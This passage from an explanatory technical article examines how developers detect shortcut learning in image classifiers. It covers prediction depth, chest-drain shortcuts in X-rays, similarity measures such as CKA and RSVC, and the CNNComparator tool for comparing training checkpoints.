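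The last row is the exception, because core-only accuracy was well above chance even though the spurious half was easier than the digits. That half was easier because one of its two classes of Japanese characters had a white patch in the corner. Core-only accuracy also varied greatly across the four runs. Two runs at 50% and two at about 88%, for example, would give nearly the same mean and spread. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in mean depth, about 1 layer, and suggest that the random starting point then determines which feature the network learns. In the two combinations where accuracy fell to chance, the differences were 1.7 and 2.8 layers.

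They also prove, under several assumptions, that the data with lower prediction depths contain more information that a convolutional network can use to predict the label. The proof requires a clear gap between the two sets of depths, so it does not cover close cases like this one.

In the Dominoes test, the experimenters could measure the prediction depth of each half of the image because they had the two halves as separate datasets. A developer who has only photographs of birds usually cannot measure the background's prediction depth separately, and has to look for signs of a shortcut in the depths of whole images.

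### From a white patch to a chest drain

The clearest result comes from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. Murali and colleagues added a 5 × 5 white patch to the images, in a different position for each class, and trained VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers. The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. On the original images, the network trained with patches was about 8% accurate, slightly below chance, while the network trained without them was about 98% accurate.

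Backgrounds had a similar but weaker effect. In one experiment, 90% of the training images showed cows on grass or birds on water. The prediction depth histogram of a ResNet18 trained on this set peaked at layer 1, and the network's accuracy was 59.9% on test images that reversed the pairing. Training with balanced backgrounds shifted the depths towards later layers and raised accuracy on the reversed images to 80.2%. A network that used only the background would have misclassified nearly all the reversed images, so the first network must have recognised many of the animals despite its early peak.

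Murali and colleagues then studied chest X-rays. In two of their datasets, most or all of the diseased patients came from a different source than the healthy ones, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the disease. The prediction depth plots for DenseNet121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, had very high peaks between layers 1 and 4 on both datasets.

Their third dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has a more realistic shortcut. The task is to detect pneumothorax, air around a lung that can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. After the first epoch, the histogram of prediction depths for a DenseNet121 had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two stayed nearly constant afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as images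 with previously undefined depths were added to it. Murali and colleagues also made heat maps, which show the image regions that an explanation method estimates were responsible for an answer. The maps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects, but such maps do not prove that a network uses what they highlight.

Performance on different groups of patients gives stronger evidence. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 for diseased patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The mean prediction depth was 53.43 in a version of the data where every diseased patient had a drain and 75.33 in a version where none did.

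These figures make it likely that the network used the drains, but the size of the effect is less certain. Patients with and without a drain may differ in other ways, such as how much of the lung has collapsed. The dataset also has no drain labels, so Murali and colleagues had to generate them with another network, and the resulting labels were imperfect.

### Early peaks without a shortcut

An image can have a low prediction depth because it shows its object clearly. Baldock and colleagues found that images with low depths both when trained on and when held out were often typical of their class, and that the networks nearly always classified them correctly. Among the birds in CIFAR-10, these were small garden birds. Simple tasks also have low depths overall. Ordinary handwritten digits had a mean depth of 2.2 in the Dominoes ranking.

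Murali and colleagues accept that an early peak is only grounds for suspicion, particularly when the task is difficult. Detecting a pneumothorax is hard even for radiologists, so a network whose prediction is settled at layer 4 of 121 is worth checking. The rule is sensible for X-rays, but it relies on human judgements of difficulty, and a task that is hard for people may be easy for a network.

Comparing against a network trained on shortcut-free data would be more objective. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) trained one network on data with a shortcut and another on data without it, then tested whether their mean prediction depths differed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, notes that this method always requires a dataset free of shortcuts, which a developer whose data contains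 an unknown shortcut may not have. The shortcuts in the experiment were also artificial, such as small red squares.

The untrained weights are a reference that is easier to obtain. Images from two scanners may differ so much in brightness that nearest neighbours can separate them before training begins. If the early peak already appears in the untrained network, it reflects similarities between the images and is not evidence that the network has learned a shortcut. The data may still contain a shortcut, but the developer would need to test whether the network uses it.

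Unequal class sizes can also produce an early peak. If only one in 30 stored X-rays shows the disease, 29 randomly chosen neighbours will include about one diseased patient. Almost every image will then be classified as healthy at the first layer, and healthy patients will have low prediction depths even if the network has learned nothing. Storing equal numbers of images from each class avoids this problem.

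Low prediction depth is more informative when the prediction is wrong. When Baldock and colleagues held out photographs of birds flying against a blue sky, networks tended to predict "airplane" from an early layer onward. When the same photographs were in the training set, the networks needed many layers to group them with the other birds. Exceptions to a shortcut could show the same pattern of low depth when held out and high depth in training. Mislabelled images also show it, so someone still has to inspect the images. Measuring both depths for the same image also requires at least two training runs, one with the image and one without.

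Prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues trained a network with a loss function that did not reward confidence and with very small steps computed from the whole training set. This network separated the classes only in its last layers, unlike a network with standard training. Histograms from two runs with different settings may therefore differ even if both networks use the same cues. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids most of this problem if the training settings do not change.

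### Shortcuts that appear in later layers

The opposite error is to miss a shortcut because there is no early peak. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet18s on 2,914 chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax. They added one of three artificial shortcuts to the images of diseased patients: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. For comparison, they trained a network on the same X-rays without a shortcut.

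After training, they attached a simple classifier to each of several layers. It averaged every channel over the image and calculated a probability of disease, p(x), from these averages. They measured its confidence as

C = Σ |p(x) − 0.5|

where the sum runs over the test images. A probability of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the total whether or not the patient is ill. Compared with the network trained on clean images, the one trained with noise was extremely overconfident from the earliest layers, while the networks trained with squares did not become much more confident until later layers.

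The late shortcuts were just as harmful. On test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the disease, Boland and colleagues compared the share of diseased patients that the network detected with and without the shortcut. The difference was 1.000 for both the noise and the fixed square, and 0.991 for the square in a random place. A difference of 1 means that the network detected every diseased patient whose image contained the shortcut and none of the others. A developer who watched only the early layers could have missed two of these three shortcuts.

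This seems to contradict the patch experiment, in which a small, localised cue lowered the mean depth to about 1. The choice of classifier may partly explain the difference. Averaging a channel dilutes a small cue: if a square covers 1% of the map and increases the activations there by 1, the average rises by only 0.01. The nearest-neighbour method compares activations position by position, so it can easily match patches that are always in the same place. The confidence measurements also come from finished networks, so they cannot show how early in training the squares became influential.

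Results for real chest drains are similarly mixed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached 17 classifiers to the ResNet50 image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model. Patterns consistent with drains appeared at later layers than patterns consistent with scanner noise. Murali and colleagues associate drains with early peaks, but one of those peaks was at layer 40, a third of the way through their network. They also found that a very small convolutional network could barely detect drains, with an AUC of 0.58. Drains are therefore probably harder to detect than scanner noise but easier to detect than the disease.

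Even a clear early peak does not identify the layers responsible for a shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated which layers are responsible by dividing networks into six blocks. They trained the first few blocks on clean data and the rest on data with a shortcut, then extended the clean part one block at a time. The table shows the share of the shortcut's extra errors that disappeared as each block of a ResNet18 was added to the clean part. The shortcuts were a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and a correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

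| Block | Digit in the corner | Background | Gender and hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first convolution) | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 11.7% | −3.2% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 27.2% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

The middle and later blocks mattered most, even for the digit in the corner. These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have left the first block little to learn. In networks trained from random weights, the first block did contribute.

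Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained only one block at a time on clean data. For the digit in the corner, the most effective block of the ResNet18 removed 66.0% of the extra errors. The figures for all six blocks add up to about 144%, so their effects overlap and a developer cannot assign each layer a separate share of the shortcut.

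## Measuring what changed between two checkpoints

The argument for comparing checkpoints also depends on channels and neurons remaining comparable. This premise fails for networks from separate runs but is much safer within one run.

### Why channel numbers match only within a run

The example below uses a layer with two filters, each one pixel wide. Channel 1 is the yellow detector described earlier. Channel 2 is a blue detector with the same bias of −1 but with the signs of the three weights reversed (−1, −1 and 2). The next layer combines the two channels into a score for "buttercup". In the second network, the two channels are swapped, along with their outgoing weights.

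| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Buttercup score | Yellow pixel | Blue pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yellow detector | Blue detector | 2 × channel 1 − channel 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Swapped | Blue detector | Yellow detector | −channel 1 + 2 × channel 2 | 2 | −1 |

The two networks give the same score for every possible image, although the filters in one layer are in a different order. Subtracting the filters index by index puts the original layer at a distance of 6.9 from its reordered copy, but only 3.7 from a layer of zeros.

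A layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a run arrives at. Channels from two runs must therefore be matched before they can be compared. One method, hard correlation match, is to run the same images through both networks, correlate every channel of one with every channel of the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This works perfectly when one network is a copy of the other with its channels reordered, but two real runs may learn different sets of detectors, leaving some channels without a good match.

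Checkpoints of one run mostly avoid this problem because training changes the weights in small steps and never reorders them. Two channels could swap only if their filters and outgoing weights gradually changed to each other's values. Minimizing the loss doesn't favor this, since the swapped network has the same loss as the original.

A channel with the same index in two checkpoints can still play a different role in each. Its filter weights can drift until it detects something new, although most neurons in the small networks of Qiu and colleagues kept responding to one cue. Its role can also change while its own weights stay the same, if its inputs change. For example, if a second-layer channel sums two first-layer channels and one of them changes from a yellow detector to an edge detector, the second-layer channel also responds to something new.

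Correlation matching can serve as a check here. The correlations below, between three channels at two checkpoints, are invented.

| | Channel 1, epoch 100 | Channel 2, epoch 100 | Channel 3, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, epoch 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Channel 2, epoch 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Channel 3, epoch 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Channel 1 has kept its role, but channels 2 and 3 each resemble the other's later version more than their own. Pairing channels by index gives an average correlation of 0.53, and the best pairing gives 0.8. Subtracting one checkpoint's channel 2 from the other's would therefore be misleading.

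This check needs images in which colour and shape vary independently. On ordinary training images, where nearly every round-petalled flower is yellow, the activations of a channel that switched from detecting petal shape to detecting colour would still correlate strongly with its earlier ones, so the check would miss the switch.

### Distances between weights

The simplest measure of how much a layer has changed is the Euclidean distance between its weights at the two checkpoints:

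D = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the earlier weights and y₁ to yₙ the later ones. Zeng and colleagues calculate this distance for every layer and use it to shade the layers in their network diagram. Larger layers tend to have larger distances simply because they have more weights. If every weight moves by 0.01, the distance is 0.32 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 3.2 in a layer of 100,000. Dividing the distance by √n removes this effect.

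Most weights are close to zero, so a small absolute change can be a large relative one. The usual formula for relative change divides by the starting value, which gives enormous results when that value is tiny. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the relative percent difference, which divides by the average size of the two values:

d = 2|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

The result always lies between 0 and 2, and is undefined only if both weights are exactly zero.

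| Earlier weight | Later weight | Absolute change | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |

The first two rows have the same absolute change, but d is about 50 times larger for the smaller weight. The third and fourth rows show a weakness of d. Any weight that changes sign gets a value of exactly 2, because the distance between a positive and a negative number equals the sum of their sizes. A tiny weight that crosses zero therefore gets the same value as a large weight that reverses its effect. In a layer with many near-zero weights, the highest values of d may belong to the weights that matter least. It is safer to read d together with the absolute change, and the histogram in Zeng and colleagues' tool combines the two.

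### Weight changes that leave the output alone

Neither measure accounts for how the next layer uses a channel. As the doubled yellow filter showed, a filter can grow without affecting any prediction if the next layer's weights on it shrink by the same factor. This works for any positive factor c, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). With c = 10, the yellow filter moves 23.8, nine times its original length, and d is 1.64 for each of its four numbers and for the outgoing weights.

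Training is unlikely to produce exactly this case, but it can come close. The loss stays constant along such a rescaling, so its gradient does not push the weights in that direction. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, does push them that way when a channel's incoming and outgoing weights differ in size. Batch normalisation, which ResNets and many other networks include, gives each channel a standard spread of values and so cancels any change in the filter's scale. In such a network, weight decay can shrink a filter for many epochs with almost no effect on what the network computes.

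One remedy is to compare only the direction of a filter's weights, using the cosine of the angle between the earlier and later versions. For the rescaled yellow filter, the cosine is 1, which correctly indicates no change. But the cosine is still 0.96 when a drop in the bias from −1 to −2 switches the detector off. The developer has to look at activations to find out whether a filter still detects anything.

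### Comparing how two checkpoints arrange images

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether two checkpoints treat the same pairs of images as similar. The developer runs a set of images through both checkpoints and records one layer's activations in two tables, with a row for each image and a column for each channel. (Keeping every position of every channel as a separate column is also possible.) They subtract each column's average. Then, for each pair of images, they multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products. If K_ij is the result for images i and j at the earlier checkpoint and L_ij the result at the later one,

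CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each image paired with itself. The value is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, give an equivalent formula based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence.

A small example uses four pictures of flowers, one for each combination of round or pointed petals and yellow or blue colour. At the earlier checkpoint, one channel is 1 for round petals and −1 for pointed ones, after subtracting the average. At the later checkpoint, the layer also has a colour channel, which is 1 for yellow and −1 for blue.

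| Pair of pictures | Number of such pairs | K (shape only) | L (shape and colour) | K × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Same shape, different colour | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same colour, different shape | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different shape and colour | 4 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The products of the matching entries of K and L add up to 16, the squared entries of K add up to 16, and the squared entries of L add up to 32, so CKA = 16/√(16 × 32) = 0.71.

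The order of the channels does not affect CKA, because each similarity is a sum over all of them. The original and swapped networks have a CKA of 1 without matching their channels first, so conclusions from CKA do not depend on the second premise. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant does not change CKA either.

Rescaling a single channel can lower CKA even when the network's output stays the same. If the later network's shape channel grows tenfold and the next layer compensates, CKA between the original and rescaled versions of the layer is again 0.71, as low as when the colour detector appeared.

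### How a shortcut can escape CKA

The opposite error is more serious for a developer looking for shortcuts. CKA gives most weight to the channels that vary most between images, while the network's output may depend on channels that hardly vary. If the new colour channel in the example has values of a and −a instead of 1 and −1, the formula becomes

CKA = 1/√(1 + a⁴)

CKA is 0.71 for a = 1, 0.97 for a = 0.5 and 0.99995 for a = 0.1. Suppose the task is to recognise round petals, and the earlier network's score is the shape channel alone. The later network multiplies the colour channel by 20 and adds it to the shape channel. With a = 0.1, colour contributes 2 or −2 to the score and shape only 1 or −1, so the later network labels every yellow flower "round" and every blue one "pointed". Accuracy on the conflict pictures, the yellow pointed flower and the blue round one, drops from 100% to 0%,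 even though CKA between the two networks is 0.99995.

Other channels can mask a cue's effect on CKA even when the cue is not weak. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated channels with equal variance and gains a colour channel with the same variance, CKA falls only to 0.995.

CKA also depends only on the layer's activations, not on the weights applied to them. Refitting only the last layer, as Qiu and colleagues did, can sharply reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature while the CKA of every earlier layer stays at exactly 1.

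Finally, CKA can miss the change if the images are poorly chosen. If the developer uses only yellow round flowers and blue pointed ones, the colour channel separates the images exactly as the shape channel does, and CKA is 1 however strong the colour channel is. The images have to include enough cases in which the suspected cue does not match the label.

In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) pruned trained networks by setting the smallest weights to zero, then compared each network with its original version. With 40% of the weights removed, CKA was often still above 0.8, while accuracy had often fallen much more steeply. The gap between CKA and accuracy was most pronounced in vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks, and pruning is a different kind of change from training. Still, the results show that a CKA of 0.8 or more does not guarantee that two networks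 behave alike.

### Testing similarity measures on known shortcuts

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested whether 24 similarity measures, including CKA, can distinguish networks that learned a shortcut from networks that did not. They assigned a colour to each class in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and added a small coloured dot at a random place in each image. In different versions of the training data, the dot's colour matched the class in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and gave no information about the class in the rest.

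The researchers trained five networks on each version of the training data, using different random seeds, and measured their accuracy on test images with random dots. Networks that relied on the dots did worse on these images. They dropped the 25% and 50% groups, which were not clearly distinct from the others, leaving three groups of five networks.

Each measure was then applied to the last hidden layer of every pair of networks, again on images with random dots. A good measure should give two networks from the same group a higher similarity than two from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. Random ranking would give about 0.29, because 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs. The table shows the scores of seven measures for the five convolutional networks.

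| Measure | What it compares | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | VGG11 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between pairs of images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | Each image's nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard correlation match | Channels after the best pairing | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
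| Permutation Procrustes | Activations after the best reordering of channels | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVCCA | Correlated directions, without the weakest ones | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Magnitude difference | Overall strength of the activations | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

CKA's perfect separation of the groups is consistent with the flower example, because the dots were an extreme shortcut. A network trained with perfectly reliable dots could classify all 100 classes by colour, so the cue probably accounted for much of the variation in its last layer. Klabunde and colleagues also kept only groups whose behaviour clearly differed. The result shows that CKA can detect a large difference in what networks rely on, but not how well it would detect a faint cue that affects one class. SVCCA may have scored poorly partly because it discards the directions with the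 least variance before comparing the rest.

The test also compares finished networks from separate runs, not checkpoints of one run. Checkpoints should be easier to compare in that they share a starting point, so random differences between runs do not obscure the effect of the shortcut. But they are also harder to compare, because a network at epoch 100 differs from the same network at epoch 10 in everything it has learned in between, while Klabunde and colleagues varied only the dots and the random seeds.

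A low CKA does not identify the cause of the difference. In other tests on ResNet18, CKA also distinguished networks trained with different shares of random labels, with a score of 1.00, and networks trained with different amounts of image augmentation (the use of altered copies of the training images), with a score of 0.90. A CKA of 0.6 between two checkpoints could therefore reflect a new shortcut, memorised labels or a better petal detector.

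In 2026, Khandait and Gerken used the same benchmark to test new versions of CKA. Multi-Scale CKA treats the similarities between images as the probabilities of a random walk from one image to another, and also compares where the walk leads after several steps. AD-CKA combines the walks of several layers to compare whole networks instead of single layers. On the shortcut test with ResNet18, Multi-Scale CKA and ordinary CKA both scored 1.00. AD-CKA scored 0.91, so using more layers did not help here.

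The new versions made a much larger difference for BERT, a language model, where the shortcut was an extra token that gave away the answer. Ordinary linear CKA scored 0.38, not far above chance, and Multi-Scale CKA scored 1.00. RBF-CKA, an older variant that bases similarity on the distance between activations, also scored 1.00. The perfect scores of linear CKA on images therefore do not generalize to every kind of network and shortcut.

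Smaller differences in behaviour are harder to detect, even on images. Khandait and Gerken report how well each measure tracks differences in accuracy between networks that vary only in their random seed. For linear CKA, the rank correlation ranged from −0.20 for VGG19 to 0.36 for ResNet18. None of the new measures exceeded 0.38 on any of the five convolutional networks. Networks that differ only in seed probably have similar accuracy, which makes the test difficult, but the results give developers little reason to expect small changes in CKA to predict changes in performance.

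### Finding out what differs

A single similarity score cannot show whether a layer has learned to detect petals or the color yellow. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that compares networks one visual concept at a time.

RSVC starts from the images that a network assigns to one class and cuts them into patches. It runs the patches through the network and approximates one layer's activations as a combination of ten recurring patterns:

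A ≈ UW

Each row of A contains the activations for one patch. Each row of W is a pattern across channels that Kondapaneni and colleagues call a concept, and each entry of U is the strength of one concept in one patch. A person can identify a concept by looking at the patches where it is strongest, such as patches of sky or of a blue jay's tail.

The method then fits a linear regression that predicts these strengths from the second network's activations on the same patches. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the similarity score for that concept. A score near 1 means the second network also encodes the concept, and a score near 0 means the regression could not predict its strengths from those activations. The order of the second network's channels does not matter because the regression can combine any of them.

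Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on a shortcut they had planted. They trained two ResNet-18s to identify birds and added a pink square at a random position in some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, so it was a useful cue. For the second, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it carried no information about the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test set. A shortcut for one species among hundreds has little effect on average accuracy.

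One of the first network's concepts for the eider responded mainly to the pink square. Its similarity score with the second network was about 0, while two other concepts scored high. The regression's largest errors helped explain the difference. It predicted values too low for patches with the square and too high for patches of background, because the second network could not tell the two apart. A developer who did not already suspect the pink square could have discovered the shortcut from these patches, but not from CKA.

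The method also produced interpretable results without a planted cue. One ResNet50 concept responded to hands lifting barbells. The regression from a small vision transformer overestimated this response for pictures of weight plates and underestimated it for pictures of people, which suggests the transformer had no separate feature for hands lifting weights.

A concept that only one network encodes may have little influence on that network's predictions. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore estimated how much each concept contributed to the output. They also replaced the strengths of one concept in the first network with those predicted from the second, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the first network's classifier. For important concepts, worse predictions led to larger changes in the output, while replacing unimportant concepts made no difference.

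RSVC represents each class with ten concepts, which only approximate a layer's activations, and the quality of the approximation varies between networks. A faint cue might not get a concept, for much the same reason that it hardly affects CKA. As a baseline, Kondapaneni and colleagues predict each network's concepts from its own activations. If that prediction is poor, a low score between two networks is weak evidence that they differ.

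The pink-square experiment compared separate networks, but the same method could compare two checkpoints of one run. Predicting the later checkpoint's concepts from the earlier checkpoint's activations would pick out the concepts that are new. This could be unreliable when the earlier checkpoint comes from the start of the run, because it has not learned to ignore anything, whereas the second network in the experiment had learned to ignore the square. Even random filters respond differently to pink and green, so a regression might recover the colour from an untrained network and produce a high similarity for a cue that only the later checkpoint uses. The developer would therefore also have to compare how much the concept contributes to the output at each checkpoint.

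## CNNComparator: comparing two checkpoints from network to neuron

CNNComparator is a web-based program that displays weight distances, relative changes and activations for two checkpoints of one network. Zeng and colleagues built it because developers usually follow a training run only through accuracy and loss, which show that a network has improved but not what changed inside it. TensorBoard, which they considered the best monitoring tool available, plotted the distribution of a network's weights, but users had to do any further analysis themselves.

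A network may have millions of weights, too many to inspect, and a single weight means little by itself. CNNComparator therefore starts with the whole network and narrows down to a layer, a channel and finally what Zeng and colleagues call the neuron level, where the user mostly sees small blocks of weights. It also runs the same picture through both checkpoints to pair the weights with activations.

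Both checkpoints must come from the same run. Zeng and colleagues saw no feasible way to interpret the differences that random starting weights create between runs, so they began with comparisons within one run, which they call an easier problem.

### Four linked views

The user starts with the network architecture view, a diagram of the layers. A darker shade means a greater Euclidean distance between a layer's weights at the two checkpoints. Hovering over a layer shows its name, shape and overall difference, and clicking on it opens that layer in the other views.

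The difference distribution view is a histogram of the chosen layer's weights. Each bar groups weights by absolute change, and the colours within it show relative change on the scale from 0 to 2 described earlier. The size of each coloured rectangle represents the number of weights in it. Users can hide a level of change that dominates the chart, and clicking a rectangle highlights its weights in the next view.

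The convolutional operation view shows where the highlighted weights are in the layer. Each weight in a convolutional layer belongs to a filter, an input channel, a row and a column, so the weights form a four-dimensional block. The program flattens this block into a grid, where each column is one filter and each cell contains the weights that the filter applies to one input channel. The yellow detector from earlier would be a column of three cells, for red, green and blue, with one weight in each. If training changed only its blue weight, only the third cell would darken. The grid has no cell for the bias, although lowering the bias can switch the detector off.

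The layer's input and output channels appear next to the grid and are also coloured by the difference between the checkpoints. A dark cell means its weights have changed, while a dark output channel means the channel now responds differently to the selected picture. The user can zoom in, hover to see a position, or click a cell to see its individual weights.

Clicking an input or output channel brings up image patches in the performance comparison view. The program crops these patches using selective search, an algorithm that proposes parts of an image likely to contain objects, and ranks them by how strongly they activate the chosen channel. Hovering over a patch highlights its position in the selected image. Two bar charts in the same view show the class probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to that image.

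A user can get from a dark layer to a piece of a photograph in a few clicks. But the program does not calculate whether the highlighted weights caused the channel's new response or whether that response affected the prediction, so the user has to infer both.

### The flower case study

Zeng and colleagues demonstrated the program on AlexNet, an early deep network with five convolutional layers and then fully connected ones. They trained it on photographs of 17 kinds of flowers, 80 of each, from the dataset that Nilsback and Zisserman (2006) introduced in *A Visual Vocabulary for Flower Classification*. After 100 epochs, accuracy was 97.2% on the training set and 72.79% on the validation set. They then compared the checkpoints from epochs 10 and 100.

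The later checkpoint did considerably better on the picture they selected. In the architecture view, they noticed a large change in the fifth convolutional layer, so they opened it. The histogram showed that most of the layer's weights had changed very little. They hid the small changes and highlighted a group of larger ones. The positions of these larger changes in the grid looked random at first, but on closer inspection they saw that some neurons were highly activated.

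For the selected picture, some channels differed more between the checkpoints than others. In one channel, the patches from epoch 100 seemed to capture more detail, while those from epoch 10 seemed more abstract. The CNNComparator paper concluded that the earlier checkpoint was more likely to misclassify the picture mainly because its features were not detailed enough.

The later checkpoint, from epoch 100, also made mistakes. It labelled a daffodil "buttercup". Zeng and colleagues explained that the checkpoint mainly captured yellow, the dominant colour of the buttercup class.

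### What a large change in the fifth layer means

The architecture view uses the plain Euclidean distance, which tends to be larger for layers with more weights. The online notes *Quick cheatsheet* include a copy of TFLearn's AlexNet script for the same flowers. Zeng and colleagues used TFLearn, and if they kept the script's layout, their five convolutional layers had the following sizes. The last column shows the distance if every weight moved by 0.01.

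| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Input channels | Weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 3 | 34,848 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 96 | 614,400 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 256 | 884,736 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 384 | 1,327,104 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 384 | 884,736 | 9.4 |

If every weight changed by the same amount, the fourth layer would be the darkest of the five. A fifth layer darker than the third and fourth would therefore have changed more per weight than they did, since its size alone would not make it darker. But a pale first layer could still have changed as much per weight as the fifth.

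The distance a layer moves, even corrected for size, does not measure how much the network depends on the change. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this by resetting one layer of a fully trained network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint and measuring accuracy without retraining. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its random starting weights greatly reduced accuracy, while resetting a later layer did little harm. They also measured how far each layer had moved, divided by the square root of its number of weights, and found no obvious correlation between that distance and the loss of accuracy.

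The pattern was similar in VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers with fully connected ones on top, like AlexNet. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, the early layers were sensitive to resetting and the late ones were robust. In ResNets, the sensitive layers were spread through the network. Resetting a single block of a ResNet50, other than the first block of each stage, raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.40% to an average of 9.77%.

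AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer could therefore have changed a great deal with little effect on how the network classifies the daffodil. To check this with the two checkpoints, a developer could put the fifth layer from epoch 10 into the network from epoch 100 and see whether the output is still "buttercup". If it is, the change in that layer was not necessary for the error. A different output would be harder to interpret, because the old layer would be receiving inputs from earlier layers that had trained for 90 more epochs. Testing layers one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Zhang and colleagues found that layers that could be reset individually with little harm to performance often could not be reset together.

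### Yellow patches from a yellow flower

The evidence that a channel detects yellow comes from patches that activated it strongly. But the program crops these patches from the selected picture, and most distinctive regions of a daffodil photograph are yellow. A channel that detects petal edges and one that detects yellow would both respond most strongly to pieces of petal. Patches from white daffodils, yellow cars and blue irises would distinguish the two.

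The choice of channel adds to the uncertainty. In the layout above, the fifth layer has 256 output channels, and a user who clicks through them will probably find some with yellow patches in any network trained on flowers. Finding one does not show that the layer as a whole mainly captures yellow, let alone that this channel raised the score for "buttercup".

Recolouring the photograph would be a more direct test, but the case study has no recoloured images. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, using other networks and datasets, including Flowers-102, a related set with 102 kinds of flowers. They trained ResNet18s and then shifted the hue of the test images by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which can turn yellow into green, blue or pink. They repeated this with networks trained with colour jitter, which randomly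 changes the colours of the training images. The table shows accuracy, and the columns for shifted images give the average over all the shifts.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, original images | Ordinary training, shifted images | Colour jitter, original images | Colour jitter, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.79% | 13.41% | 68.75% | 68.44% |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 69.87% | 37.56% | 72.71% | 72.30% |
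| Stanford Cars | 76.54% | 55.59% | 80.59% | 80.65% |
| ImageNet | 69.71% | 54.72% | 69.37% | 67.10% |

The drop was largest for flowers. Evidently, a network that learns to recognise flowers from ordinary photographs can come to depend heavily on colour. This makes Zeng and colleagues' explanation plausible, although their network had a different design and far fewer classes.

The network trained with jitter could not rely on particular hues, yet it was slightly more accurate on the original flowers. Shape and texture must therefore have been enough to reach that accuracy. Jitter may also have helped by making the training images more varied, since it raised accuracy on cars too, and a car's colour is little help in identifying its model.

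Sensitivity to recolouring is not always a defect. A botanist who uses both colour and shape would also hesitate over a blue daffodil. Nilsback and Zisserman built their own classifier for the 17 species from separate descriptions of colour, shape and texture, and the combination performed far better than baselines such as colour alone.

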